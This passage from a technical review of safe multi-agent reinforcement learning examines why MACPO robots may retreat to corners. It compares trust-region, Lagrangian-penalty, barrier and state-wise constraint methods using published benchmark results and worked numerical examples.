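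Their table of settings lists the learning rates, discount factor, episode lengths and seeds, but no cost limit or KL radius for MACPO. It also omits the batch size and the maximum number of line-search steps, both of which are inputs in Gu and colleagues' MACPO pseudocode. It gives a policy learning rate, but MACPO's step length depends on the KL radius instead.

The retreat would be excessive under any cost limit, but the missing values affect how much of it can be blamed on MACPO. A limit of zero can itself lead to poor reward, so if that was the setting, much of the blame might belong to whoever chose it.

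Batch size matters even more. If MACPO used batches of 16,000 steps, as in the original experiments with walking robots, 1.5 million steps gave it only about 94 updates, and its robots might not have finished learning. If it updated after every episode, it had 30,000 updates, each with a cost estimate from one episode, so a single brief contact could trigger a recovery step even when the policy was mostly safe. These two versions would fail for very different reasons, and the published settings don't show which is closer to the version in the pictures.

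Wang and colleagues also adapted the competing methods to continuous time by adding a training loss from EPI to their critics. The loss penalises predictions that do not fit a differential equation for how value should change from moment to moment. This was meant to make the comparison about safety mechanisms alone, which is a sensible aim, but the change may not have affected every method equally.

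The equation works best when value changes smoothly from place to place, but a penalty that jumps from 0 to 10 at an obstacle's edge makes value jump too. Wang and colleagues show this in a small task with two masses on springs, where the correct values are known. When they left out EPI's reformulation and treated the constraint as a collision penalty, the critic's predictions were so inflated that they had to divide them by 20 to fit them on the same plot. The resulting actions were also unstable.

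MACPO lacks EPI's reformulation. If its cost critics went wrong in a similar way, the robots' caution could have come from an error that the original MACPO would not have made. But removing the same loss from EPI made only a minor difference on the particle tasks, which is some evidence against this explanation, because the loss may matter little in MACPO too.

Testing MACPO without the extra loss would answer the question. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on Line and Target for two other methods, CBF and MAPPO-Lagrangian. With both, agents ended further from their targets on average than with EPI. The test did not include MACPO, so the study has no result for the algorithm as Gu and colleagues designed it.

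Wang and colleagues have released their code, where researchers can look for the cost limit, KL radius and batch size. Knowing these would let others repeat the MACPO runs and try different values. Finding out how large the robots' imagined obstacles were, or what caused the retreat, would still require new measurements.

### Reports from other researchers

There appears to be no independent report of MACPO agents retreating to corners. The closest findings are about agents that earn little reward or avoid danger in other ways, and most suggest causes other than the trust region.

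Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, compared MACPO with several other methods in the same month that Wang and colleagues' study came out. They call only MAPPO-Lagrangian "overly conservative" and place MACPO between the cautious and the reckless methods. In their tests on simulated robots with speed limits, MACPO's best return within the cost limit was less than half of MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but its highest average cost during training was 79, against 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Since MACPO earned less reward while running more risk, it has some problem other than caution.

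A more direct warning about stalled agents comes from Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. They ran MACPO on a two-legged robot that incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed threshold, with a cost limit of 25. After a million steps, the robot had a reward of 207 and a cost of zero, which looks like extreme timidity. Shmueli and Shperberg put it down to a policy that had not yet learned to move. After ten million steps, the reward was 1,374 and the cost was 22, so the robot was by then using most of the risk it was allowed. (Both figures are averages of only two runs.)

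Formation's 1.5 million training steps are much closer to the earlier of those two points. The comparison is rough, because a disc that accelerates in any direction has far less to learn than a robot with legs. Short training also explains a robot that stays put better than one that heads for a corner. Still, one would want to see how MACPO's robots behave after longer training before concluding that they had settled on hiding.

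Shmueli and Shperberg saw agents avoid danger at the expense of their task, but this happened in their own method, which puts a weight on cost and has no KL trust region. In a simulated battle between two teams of eight soldiers, with cost weighted five times as heavily as reward, the agents learned to stay out of combat until time ran out and won no battles. This didn't even keep the cost down, because the team also incurred cost for its surviving soldiers if any enemies were left. MACPO won no battles on this map either, but Shmueli and Shperberg do not report that its soldiers hid.

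Planners that do not learn a policy can be similarly cautious. In *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on a task where agents had to navigate around one another. One was MPPI, which simulates many action sequences and favours those with the best outcomes. Its agents took "highly conservative" paths to avoid collisions, although MPPI has no trust region.

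## The case that trust-region methods are not cautious enough

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) says that CPO, the single-agent method that MACPO extends, tends to oscillate around its cost limit and overshoot it. The paper attributes this to noisy cost estimates and to the limit having no effect on an update until the policy is already close to it.

Trust-region methods can be both too cautious and not cautious enough. An agent that keeps overshooting its limit and recovering looks reckless when the limit is generous, but the same cycle can drive it away from its task when the limit is near zero.

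### How far CPO overshoots

Milosevic and colleagues compared their method, C-TRPO, with CPO and eight others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four tasks reward a simulated robot for the distance it covers and penalise high speed. The other four involve navigating around hazards or staying inside a boundary. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds.

*Cost regret* is the total amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit over all updates. Updates within the limit count as zero, so later caution can't cancel out an earlier violation. CPO's cost regret ranged from 117 on HumanoidVelocity to 6,067 on CarButton, where a robot has to press buttons among hazards. If each update used 20,000 steps, a common default for this benchmark, CPO exceeded the limit on CarButton by an average of about 12 per update. The usual limit on these tasks is 25.

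OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares CPO with three other methods on four tasks, using five seeds and 10 million steps. It classes CPO and PPOLag as "radical" because they earned the highest rewards but their costs fluctuated widely. PPOLag puts an adjustable weight on cost. The study classes PCPO, a close relative of CPO, as conservative. PCPO first takes a step towards higher reward, then moves the result back towards the feasible policies.

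The OmniSafe plots pool episodes from all of training, so they don't separate early overshoots from late ones. They also omit points more than three standard deviations from the rest, which could hide the worst violations. But the numbers from Milosevic and colleagues support the same ranking. On AntVelocity, CPO earned 3,107 with a cost regret of 1,324, while PCPO earned 1,710 with a cost regret of 251.

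CPO is not unusually risky compared with other methods in the field. OmniSafe found that PPOLag's costs fluctuated even more than CPO's, and in tests by Milosevic and colleagues, PPOLag had higher cost regret than CPO on all eight tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) did not test CPO, but it did test FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same problem with less computation. FOCOPS finished training with a cost below 25 in 83% of the paper's environments.

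### From overshoot to recovery and back

The two-weight robot from the worked update shows how the cycle arises. Near the limit, each update can use up all the estimated slack, so the robot ends up over the limit if its cost estimate is too low.

The next batch of data brings a new error. If the robot now overestimates its cost, a small violation can look too large to fix in one update and trigger a recovery step. Recovery creates slack, which the robot then uses to move back towards the obstacle.

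| Update | True slack before | Estimated slack | Change in cost | True slack after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.099 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.10 (recovery) | 0.06 | −0.100 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | +0.09 | −0.03 | +0.099 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.10 (recovery) | 0.07 | −0.100 |

After four updates, the robot has broken its limit twice and gained no reward. With correct estimates, it would have gained about 0.13 without breaking the limit. The errors in the table are no larger than 0.10, and errors of that size can easily occur by chance in a batch of 16 episodes.

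The linear approximation adds to the overshoot because cost tends to rise faster as a robot gets closer to an obstacle. Suppose the expected cost is the square of the robot's closeness and the limit is 0.25. At a closeness of 0.42, the linear approximation predicts that the robot will reach the limit at a closeness of 0.508, where the true cost is 0.258. The robot overshoots by 0.008, but its next correction brings it to within 0.0001 of the limit. In this example, overshoots caused by curvature alone quickly die out, so the cycle continues only if there is noise.

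Milosevic and colleagues added random noise to the cost critic's predictions on AntVelocity and found that cost regret rose with the amount of noise. They ran this test on C-TRPO rather than CPO, so it doesn't show how much of CPO's overshoot comes from noise.

### When the limit is zero

A robot that touches a hazard for a step or two usually still has slack under a cost limit of 25, but slack can never be positive under a limit of zero, because costs are never negative. A single contact anywhere in the batch then makes the policy look unsafe, and the update switches to reducing cost.

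*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) tested CPO under a limit of zero on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 20 million steps with five seeds. CPO's reward was negative on six. In the tasks with a goal to reach, reward follows movement towards the goal, so a negative total suggests that the robots moved away rather than just hesitating. Videos showed CPO's robots avoiding the area containing the goals and hazards.

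They attribute this to recovery steps, which ignore reward and push the policy into "trivially safe" regions, such as corners without hazards. To get back to its goal, a robot would then have to raise its cost for a while, which CPO forbids. This is the closest match in the single-agent literature to the corner behaviour that Wang and colleagues saw in MACPO.

CPO was not very safe under this limit, with violations in 14% of its episodes on Point Goal. If each update used 20 episodes, about 95% of updates would have included at least one violation, and CPO would have treated the policy as unsafe. Kanwar and colleagues also measured the angle between CPO's updates and the reward gradient, which was mostly around 90° or more. At such angles, an update leaves reward unchanged or lowers it.

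Fully safe batches bring a different problem. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that safety feedback becomes sparse when violations are rare. A robot that has stopped touching hazards therefore has little data for judging the risk when it next approaches one.

CPO performed very differently under the more generous limit than under the stricter one. On PointGoal, Milosevic and colleagues recorded a reward of 20.4 and a cost of 28.2, while Kanwar and colleagues recorded a reward of −1.5 and a cost of 9.3. Kanwar's group used the hardest version of the task, so the limit may not account for the whole difference.

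A zero cost limit does not always make CPO overly cautious, though. On Hopper Velocity, a task in which a one-legged robot must obey a speed limit, CPO earned a reward of 880 at zero cost, about as much as the method Kanwar and colleagues designed for this setting. They estimate that learning requires an average cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks but well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks. This would explain why CPO worked with a zero limit on Hopper but not among obstacles.

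### C-TRPO: a trust region that shrinks near the limit

C-TRPO adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, so that moving towards the limit uses up more of the trust region as slack runs out. With the barrier that Milosevic and colleagues used, the working algorithm limits each step by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x + \frac{\beta}{2\,\text{slack}}\,(b^\top x)^2 \le \delta$$

The first term is the same as in CPO. The second grows with the predicted change in cost and is divided by the slack, so the trust region narrows in unsafe directions but stays wide in safe ones. The weight β sets the strength of the barrier, and the recommended value is β = 1.

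At a slack of 0.2, the two-weight robot's cost would rise by 0.098 under CPO and 0.037 under C-TRPO, and its reward would rise by 0.102 under CPO and 0.045 under C-TRPO. At a slack of 0.02, CPO uses all of the slack and C-TRPO uses 40% of it. In this example, C-TRPO never uses more than half of the remaining slack in one update, which leaves a margin for error.

The robot approaches its limit more slowly, but the barrier need not reduce the reward it eventually earns. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method, with continuous updates, never leaves the feasible set and converges to the best feasible policy.

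C-TRPO also changes recovery by continuing to lower cost after a violation until it falls to 80% of the limit. This rule made both CPO and C-TRPO safer, but slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. Even without the rule, C-TRPO had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier itself helps.

| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3,107 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 244 |
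| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,824 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 105 |
| HopperVelocity | 1,696 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5,570 | 5,513 | 117 | 186 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| PointPush | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

On three of the speed-limit tasks, C-TRPO cut cost regret by 70% to 91% with almost no loss of reward. On the three tasks with scattered hazards, which most resemble Formation, the differences were only 3% or 4%, and Tomilin and colleagues found that with five seeds the typical margin of error on a final score is about 22%.

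C-TRPO does not help under a zero limit, because its barrier is defined only for positive slack, which a policy can never have when the limit is zero. When Kanwar and colleagues ran it with a zero limit, its reward on Hopper Velocity was 6.9.

### SB-TRPO: a fixed share of the possible cost reduction

Kanwar and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for cost limits of zero. At each update, it calculates two permitted steps, the one that would reduce cost most and the one that would raise reward most. It then mixes them, giving reward as much weight as it can while still achieving 75% of the possible cost reduction. Requiring 100% would reproduce CPO's behaviour.

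When the two-weight robot is far over its limit, CPO's recovery step lowers both cost and reward by 0.100, while SB-TRPO lowers both by about 0.075. SB-TRPO preserves only a little more reward because reward and safety conflict almost completely in this example. When the reward and safety gradients conflict less, SB-TRPO can raise reward while still lowering cost.

| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, SB-TRPO | Safe episodes, CPO | Safe episodes, SB-TRPO |
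|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | −1.6 | 0.43 | 77% | 79% |
| Point Button | −3.2 | 1.9 | 76% | 47% |
| Point Goal | −1.5 | 2.4 | 86% | 68% |
| Car Push | −1.4 | 0.53 | 93% | 71% |
| Car Goal | −0.89 | 2.1 | 82% | 66% |
| Car Circle | 0.96 | 7.5 | 99% | 99% |
| Hopper Velocity | 880 | 860 | 100% | 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8 | 49 | 99% | 98% |

The best evidence that CPO was too cautious comes from Car Circle and Swimmer Velocity, where SB-TRPO earned far more reward and was about as safe. On the five tasks with scattered hazards, SB-TRPO's average cost was higher than CPO's, so at least some of its extra reward came from violating the safety constraints.

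The idealised SB-TRPO update never increases expected cost either, so it could not get a robot out of a safe corner through a temporary violation. Its advantage must come from pursuing reward while the policy is still becoming safe, before the robot gets stuck.

SB-TRPO also ran without critics, unlike CPO. This doesn't seem to explain the difference in their results, because CPO's reward was negative on all three tasks where Kanwar and colleagues compared versions with and without critics. The same comparison means that CPO can retreat even when a faulty cost critic isn't the cause.

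### FCPO and sTRPO: penalties and unsafe examples

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit. Its method, FCPO, subtracts a penalty of σ times the predicted violation from the estimated reward, where σ is a constant, and still caps the KL divergence. The update therefore always has a solution, and FCPO needs no separate recovery step. If σ is large enough, the best policy is the same as under the hard limit.

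For the two-weight robot, the ideal FCPO update is almost identical to CPO's at every level of slack, even with σ = 5, the smallest value Sun and colleagues tested. Any large difference in results probably comes from how the algorithms compute the update. CPO calculates a single step from each batch, while FCPO takes many small gradient steps.

With a cost limit of 25, FCPO got a higher reward than CPO on all eight tasks. Sun and colleagues call CPO's behaviour conservative and, contradicting Milosevic and colleagues, say that it rarely broke the limit after early training. Their main example is a swimming robot that got a reward of 39 with CPO and 147 with FCPO. But CPO's cost in that test was 26.7, above the limit, and FCPO's was 19.4, so too much caution can't explain CPO's low reward there.

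FCPO did not cure overshoot among obstacles. Its cost was 29.8 on PointGoal and 31.4 on CarGoal, slightly higher than CPO's on both, and it earned about 6% more reward. These scores come from a single training seed per method, so small differences mean little. (The CPO and P3O entries for CarCircle are identical down to the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.)

*Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents another fix, sTRPO, which trains a second policy to represent unsafe behaviour and steers the main policy away from resembling it. On Safety-Gymnasium, sTRPO had significantly fewer violations than seven other methods, with competitive task performance. However, sTRPO could be too cautious near the limit, because an unsafe policy may also do harmless and useful things, such as driving towards the target.

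### What carries over to MACPO

Each MACPO agent takes the same kinds of constrained and recovery steps as CPO, so each can go through the same cycle of overshoot and recovery. MACPO also adds a source of error, because an agent's cost surrogate does not include the changes its teammates have just made. Suppose robot 2 has a slack of 0.02 and robot 1's new route adds 0.03 to robot 2's cost. If robot 2 uses all its slack in the same round, it ends up 0.03 over its limit and may later take a recovery step for a violation that robot 1 caused.

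The single-agent results can't show how often this happens. In the original MACPO experiments, costs settled well inside the limits, unlike the pattern Milosevic and colleagues found in CPO.

They can't settle what happened in Formation either, because the answer depends on MACPO's cost limit and batch size, which are unreported. If the limit was zero, or if both the limit and the batches were small, Kanwar and colleagues' explanation fits the retreat to corners well. If the limit was generous and the batches were large, the evidence from CPO would instead suggest robots that pass too close to obstacles. Counting MACPO's recovery steps during training on Formation would show whether its robots were caught in this cycle.

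## The case for adjustable penalties

When a robot trained with MACPO is far over its cost limit, its policy takes recovery steps that ignore reward. The main alternative is to penalise cost and adjust the penalty during training, so that every policy update still takes reward into account. MAPPO-Lagrangian, the other algorithm of Gu and colleagues, works this way. It avoids recovery steps, but a penalty that rises too slowly lets robots break their limits, and one that rises too high can prevent them from learning their task.

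### Turning a limit into a price

The Lagrangian method replaces "maximise reward while keeping cost under c" with a single expression:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - c\big)$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose an opponent picks λ to make the expression as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, the opponent can make λ large enough to outweigh any reward. If the policy has slack, the opponent does best with λ = 0, which leaves the reward unchanged. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward.

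MAPPO-Lagrangian scores each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. λ starts at an ordinary value and changes gradually during training. An action with a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4 scores 0.1 when λ is 1, so the robot takes it more often. When λ is 2, the action scores −0.3, so the robot takes it less often.

The algorithm also replaces MACPO's KL radius with a simpler device called clipping. Let r be the new policy's probability of a recorded action divided by the old policy's, and let A_λ be the action's combined score. Each agent in turn maximises the average of

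$$\min\big(r A_\lambda,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_\lambda\big)$$

Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so an agent gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. Clipping discourages large changes but doesn't firmly cap them. It also removes the need to work with the matrix H.

After each pass over the data, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha_\lambda\big[(1-\gamma)(J_C - c) + L\big]\Big)$$

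The first term in the square brackets is positive when the policy is over its limit. L is the cost surrogate for the policy changes made so far in this round. Gu and colleagues made five passes over each batch and set the multiplier learning rate α_λ to 0.001.

### An unclear starting value

The pseudocode sets every multiplier to zero at the start of each agent's update in every round. If the cost is 10 over the limit and L is negligible, five passes raise λ to only 0.0005. Read literally, the pseudocode also calculates the combined scores before the first pass, while λ is still zero, and never recalculates them, so cost would have no effect on the policy.

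In the experiments, however, MAPPO-Lagrangian's costs fell to almost zero, so the program probably works differently. The table of settings lists a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78 without explaining it. This may be the multiplier's real starting value. Anyone repeating the experiments should check the released code for the starting value and whether λ carries over between rounds.

If λ starts at 0.78 and carries over, MAPPO-Lagrangian would behave almost like a method with a fixed penalty. A constant violation of 10 would raise λ by only about 0.03 per million training steps, again ignoring L.

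### How a multiplier lags

Suppose the multiplier λ can change for the two-weight robot from the worked update, which starts with a slack of 0.05 and λ = 0. Before each policy update, λ rises by five times the violation or falls by five times the slack. This is far faster than in the published settings, so that a whole cycle fits in a short table. The update then moves the weights by a step of length 0.1 in the direction that most improves reward minus λ times cost.

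| Update | Slack before | λ | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0 | +0.098 | +0.102 |
| 2 | −0.048 | 0.24 | +0.097 | +0.102 |
| 3 | −0.145 | 0.96 | +0.018 | +0.037 |
| 4 | −0.162 | 1.78 | −0.097 | −0.092 |
| 5 | −0.066 | 2.10 | −0.098 | −0.095 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 1.94 | −0.098 | −0.094 |
| 7 | 0.131 | 1.29 | −0.082 | −0.071 |
| 8 | 0.213 | 0.22 | +0.097 | +0.102 |

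In updates 2 and 3 the robot is over its limit but still moves closer to the obstacle, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it gains. It turns back only when λ passes 1. In updates 6 and 7 the robot is within its limit again, but λ is still above 1, so it keeps retreating and gives up 0.16 of reward for no benefit.

MACPO would act sooner than the Lagrangian robot. With a slack of −0.145, it would take a recovery step and lower cost by 0.100, whereas the Lagrangian robot raises cost by 0.018. But a recovery step does not improve the robot's driving over open ground, which the Lagrangian robot improves in all eight updates. If both used exact slack values, MACPO would still do better here, gaining about 0.21 of reward without breaking its limit, while the Lagrangian robot would end up slightly worse off than it started.

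Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control theory to explain the delay. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising for as long as the policy is over its limit. It peaks around the time the policy returns to its limit, a quarter of a cycle after the worst violation. They add that proofs of convergence have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before convergence.

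### Crossing an unsafe gap

Breaking the limit for a while can be useful. Suppose a robot takes a long route north of an obstacle, and a shorter safe route runs to the south. Changing the policy gradually from one route to the other means passing through policies that hit the obstacle. MACPO stops when its estimated slack runs out, and if it overshoots slightly, a recovery step moves the policy back toward the northern route.

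A Lagrangian robot can keep going while the extra reward exceeds λ times the extra cost. Once it is more than halfway across, moving further south also lowers cost, so the penalty pushes it towards the better route. The multiplier changes slowly, which gives the robot time to cross. This is the best argument for a soft limit, and it fits Kanwar and colleagues' explanation of why CPO's robots got stuck in safe corners.

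The case for adjustable penalties is stronger in simulation than on real hardware, where every crossing of the safety boundary could mean a collision. A penalty multiplier that is already high when the robot reaches the gap would also prevent the crossing.

### A penalty before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that the multiplier λ responds late and that a policy is not penalised as it approaches its limit. The second objection is correct when the policy first approaches the limit, as in update 1 of the table. But after a violation, λ can stay positive even when the policy is well inside the limit, as in updates 6 to 8.

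Their method, Proactive CPO, replaces the multiplier with a barrier that depends on the current slack, s. (It is unrelated to the PCPO that OmniSafe tested.) The method subtracts this penalty from the reward objective:

$$\varphi(s) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\log s & \text{if } s \ge 1/\tau^2 \\[4pt] -\tau s + \frac{1}{\tau}\log \tau^2 + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve acts as the penalty weight on cost. It equals 1/(τs), where s is the slack, up to a maximum of τ. At the default τ = 20, the weight is 0.01 at a slack of 5, 1 at a slack of 0.05, and 20 at the limit and beyond. When the policy is near its limit, the method also gives a bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect cost.

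Without the bonus, the two-weight robot would stop approaching the obstacle at a slack of 0.05, where the penalty for additional cost equals the reward gained. The robot would permanently lose 0.05 of reward by leaving that slack unused. This loss matches the theoretical bound, which is 1/τ for one constraint without the bonus. Proactive CPO is therefore slightly too cautious in exchange for fewer violations. A larger τ reduces the loss, and in tests both reward and cost rose with τ.

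In the conference version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared Proactive CPO with six other methods on four speed-limit tasks, using six random seeds. The most useful comparison is with TRPOLag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier and the same KL radius of 0.01.

| Task (cost limit) | Reward, TRPOLag | Reward, Proactive CPO | Cost, TRPOLag | Cost, Proactive CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,307 | 1,342 | 259 ± 40 | 239 ± 3 |
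| Walker (333) | 2,785 | 3,572 | 295 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant (465) | 3,444 | 3,752 | 467 ± 110 | 449 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,303 | 3,747 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 |

Proactive CPO had the highest reward of any method that met the limit on all four tasks, and its costs varied much less than TRPOLag's. It also earned slightly more reward than TRPOLag on two tasks where robots drive in circles inside a boundary, and it stayed within the limit on both while TRPOLag exceeded it.

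Some of this advantage may come from the settings. Yang and colleagues capped TRPOLag's multiplier at 2, while the barrier's penalty weight can reach 20, so TRPOLag may not have been able to penalise cost enough. Barriers don't guarantee safety either, since IPO, another barrier method in the comparison, exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks.

Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that Proactive CPO's total violations fall further below those of Lagrangian methods as training continues. But the proof compares lower bounds on each method's improvement, and a difference between those bounds does not imply a difference in actual cost.

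They allow that softness may have helped TRPOLag on Hopper, where its reward still seemed to be rising late in training. They suggest the algorithm may have explored unsafe regions more widely before settling on a better policy. This is only a guess from a learning curve, and TRPOLag's average cost on that task was over the limit.

### When the price is too high

A multiplier that changes quickly can make robots too cautious. Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to press buttons among hazards, using multiplier learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1. The higher rate removed the swings in cost but lowered the robot's long-term reward, because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes.

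Their version divides the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the step size steady, so at λ = 9 reward has only a tenth of the total weight. When λ is very high, the update is almost the same as a recovery step. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* similarly warns that a large starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to violations.

TRPOLag's trained policies showed this caution. When Yang and colleagues tested trained HalfCheetah robots on ten new seeds, TRPOLag earned a reward of 2,971 at a cost of 222, less than half the limit of 450. Proactive CPO earned 3,977 at a cost of 443, so TRPOLag gave up at least 1,006 in reward that a compliant policy could earn. The trust region is an unlikely cause, since both methods had the same KL radius.

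In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but struggled to earn reward with robot arms. Methods based on CPO tended to keep their reward high but be less safe. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trust regions were the main source of excess caution.

However, a high penalty alone does not make staying in a corner the best policy. In the earlier example with three policies, the shortcut earned 8.5 more than the detour but had an expected cost of 0.90. If λ stayed above about 9.4, the detour would score higher than the shortcut, even though the shortcut was within the cost limit. But no value of λ would make waiting better than the detour, because neither has any cost. If a robot trained with a Lagrangian penalty stays in a corner, it has probably failed to discover the detour or has estimated its cost wrongly.

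### Steadier multipliers

Stooke and colleagues' answer to the delay is to make the multiplier respond to more than past violations:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the current violation (negative when there is slack), I is its running total, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The ordinary multiplier uses only I. Adding Δ makes the penalty respond faster to a violation and fall sooner when slack returns. Adding ∂ raises the penalty while cost is climbing, which can provide the early warning that Yang and colleagues find missing.

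Adding the first term to the two-weight example, with K_P = K_I = 5, brings the robot back within its limit one update sooner. Its slack then never exceeds 0.05, compared with 0.21 before, so it wastes much less time retreating. After eight updates it has gained about 0.08 of reward instead of losing 0.01.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the first term damped the swings in cost while keeping reward high over a wide range of learning rates. The last term prevented overshoot in the button-pressing task. Multiplying all rewards by 10 changed how the robot learned, because the same λ then had a tenth of its former weight relative to the rewards. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient largely fixed this. Without this rescaling, a setting like 0.78 could be strict in one task and lenient in another.

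Other researchers have had less success with this approach. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the approach and TRPOLag, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the new multiplier had a lower average cost than the ordinary one (13.7 versus 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary multiplier.

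Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, say that these improved multipliers still lag and oscillate. Their replacement uses a control technique that estimates and cancels disturbances. It cut the number of violations by up to 74% and average cost by up to 67%, though a lower average cost can also mean a robot is doing less of its task.

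*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) adds a cost estimator to steady the multiplier when there are several agents. The resulting method controlled traffic lights 10% to 13% better than three other methods. None of the three was MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the comparison doesn't show how much the estimator improves on an ordinary multiplier.

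## The case for constraining states instead of average cost

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian respond to danger differently, but both limit an agent's expected total cost. Li and Azizan argue that tasks in which a single collision could be catastrophic call for a state-wise constraint, which must hold in every state. Methods that enforce such constraints have outperformed MACPO in several tests, but they also use information that MACPO doesn't use.

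### Why a cost limit of zero is a poor substitute

Keeping the existing algorithms and setting the cost limit to zero works badly with a Lagrange multiplier, as *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) explains. A zero limit leaves no slack, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. As it grows, so do the policy's gradients in unsafe states, and training becomes unstable. On one task, the multiplier kept growing without settling at all three of the learning rates tested for it. The lowest rate gave an unsafe policy, while the other two gave unstable training and poor task performance.

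MACPO has a different problem at zero, since one contact anywhere in a batch can trigger a recovery step.

A cost of zero also doesn't show how close a robot came to violating the constraint. In Formation, a robot that narrowly misses an obstacle and one that passes far from it both have a cost of 0. State-wise methods typically use a signed measure, h, which is positive when a state violates the constraint and negative when it satisfies it. For a round robot and a round obstacle, h can be the sum of their radii minus the distance between their centres. A robot 0.3 units clear of the obstacle has h = −0.3, and one that overlaps it by 0.05 has h = 0.05.

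These methods then use the worst value of h from now on, instead of a total. A fast robot that is still 0.3 units away but can no longer brake in time already has a positive worst value. Li and Azizan consider it pointless to pursue reward from such a state, so their algorithm, MADAC, only tries to reduce the violation there. Each agent has a task policy and a safety policy, and it pursues reward only where the safety policies can keep the whole team safe.

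MADAC can still be too cautious. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, so they may settle on a combination that only a coordinated change would improve. Some states that better-coordinated agents could handle safely then count as unsafe, and the agents give up reward there.

### The epigraph form

The epigraph form is a way of handling a strict constraint without a multiplier. Let J(π) be the policy's *task cost*, which is its return with the sign reversed, and let h(π) be the worst violation it will cause. The original problem is

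$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\pi) \le 0$$

The first step adds a variable z, a budget for task cost:

$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\pi) \le 0, \quad J(\pi) \le z$$

The answer stays the same, because the smallest budget that any safe policy can meet is the task cost of the best one. (Mathematicians call the region on or above a function's graph its epigraph, which is where J(π) ≤ z puts z.)

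The second step uses the fact that two numbers are both at or below zero exactly when the larger one is:

$$\min_{z}\; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\pi}\, \max\{h(\pi),\; J(\pi) - z\} \le 0$$

This splits the problem in two. The inner problem is to find the policy that minimises the larger term for a given budget. The outer problem is to find the smallest budget for which that minimum is zero or less.

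In this example, the robot that starts 2 units from its target is 0.8 units clear of an obstacle. It can clip the obstacle, squeeze past it, take the wide detour or stay where it is. The last four columns give the larger of h and J − z for each budget, with the robot's choice in bold.

| Route | Worst h | Task cost J | z = 20 | z = 21.5 | z = 30 | z = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the obstacle | 0.05 | 19.7 | **0.05** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
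| Squeeze past | −0.05 | 21.5 | 1.5 | **0** | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Wide detour | −0.5 | 28.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 | **−0.5** | −0.5 |
| Stay put | −0.8 | 79.0 | 59 | 57.5 | 49 | **−0.8** |

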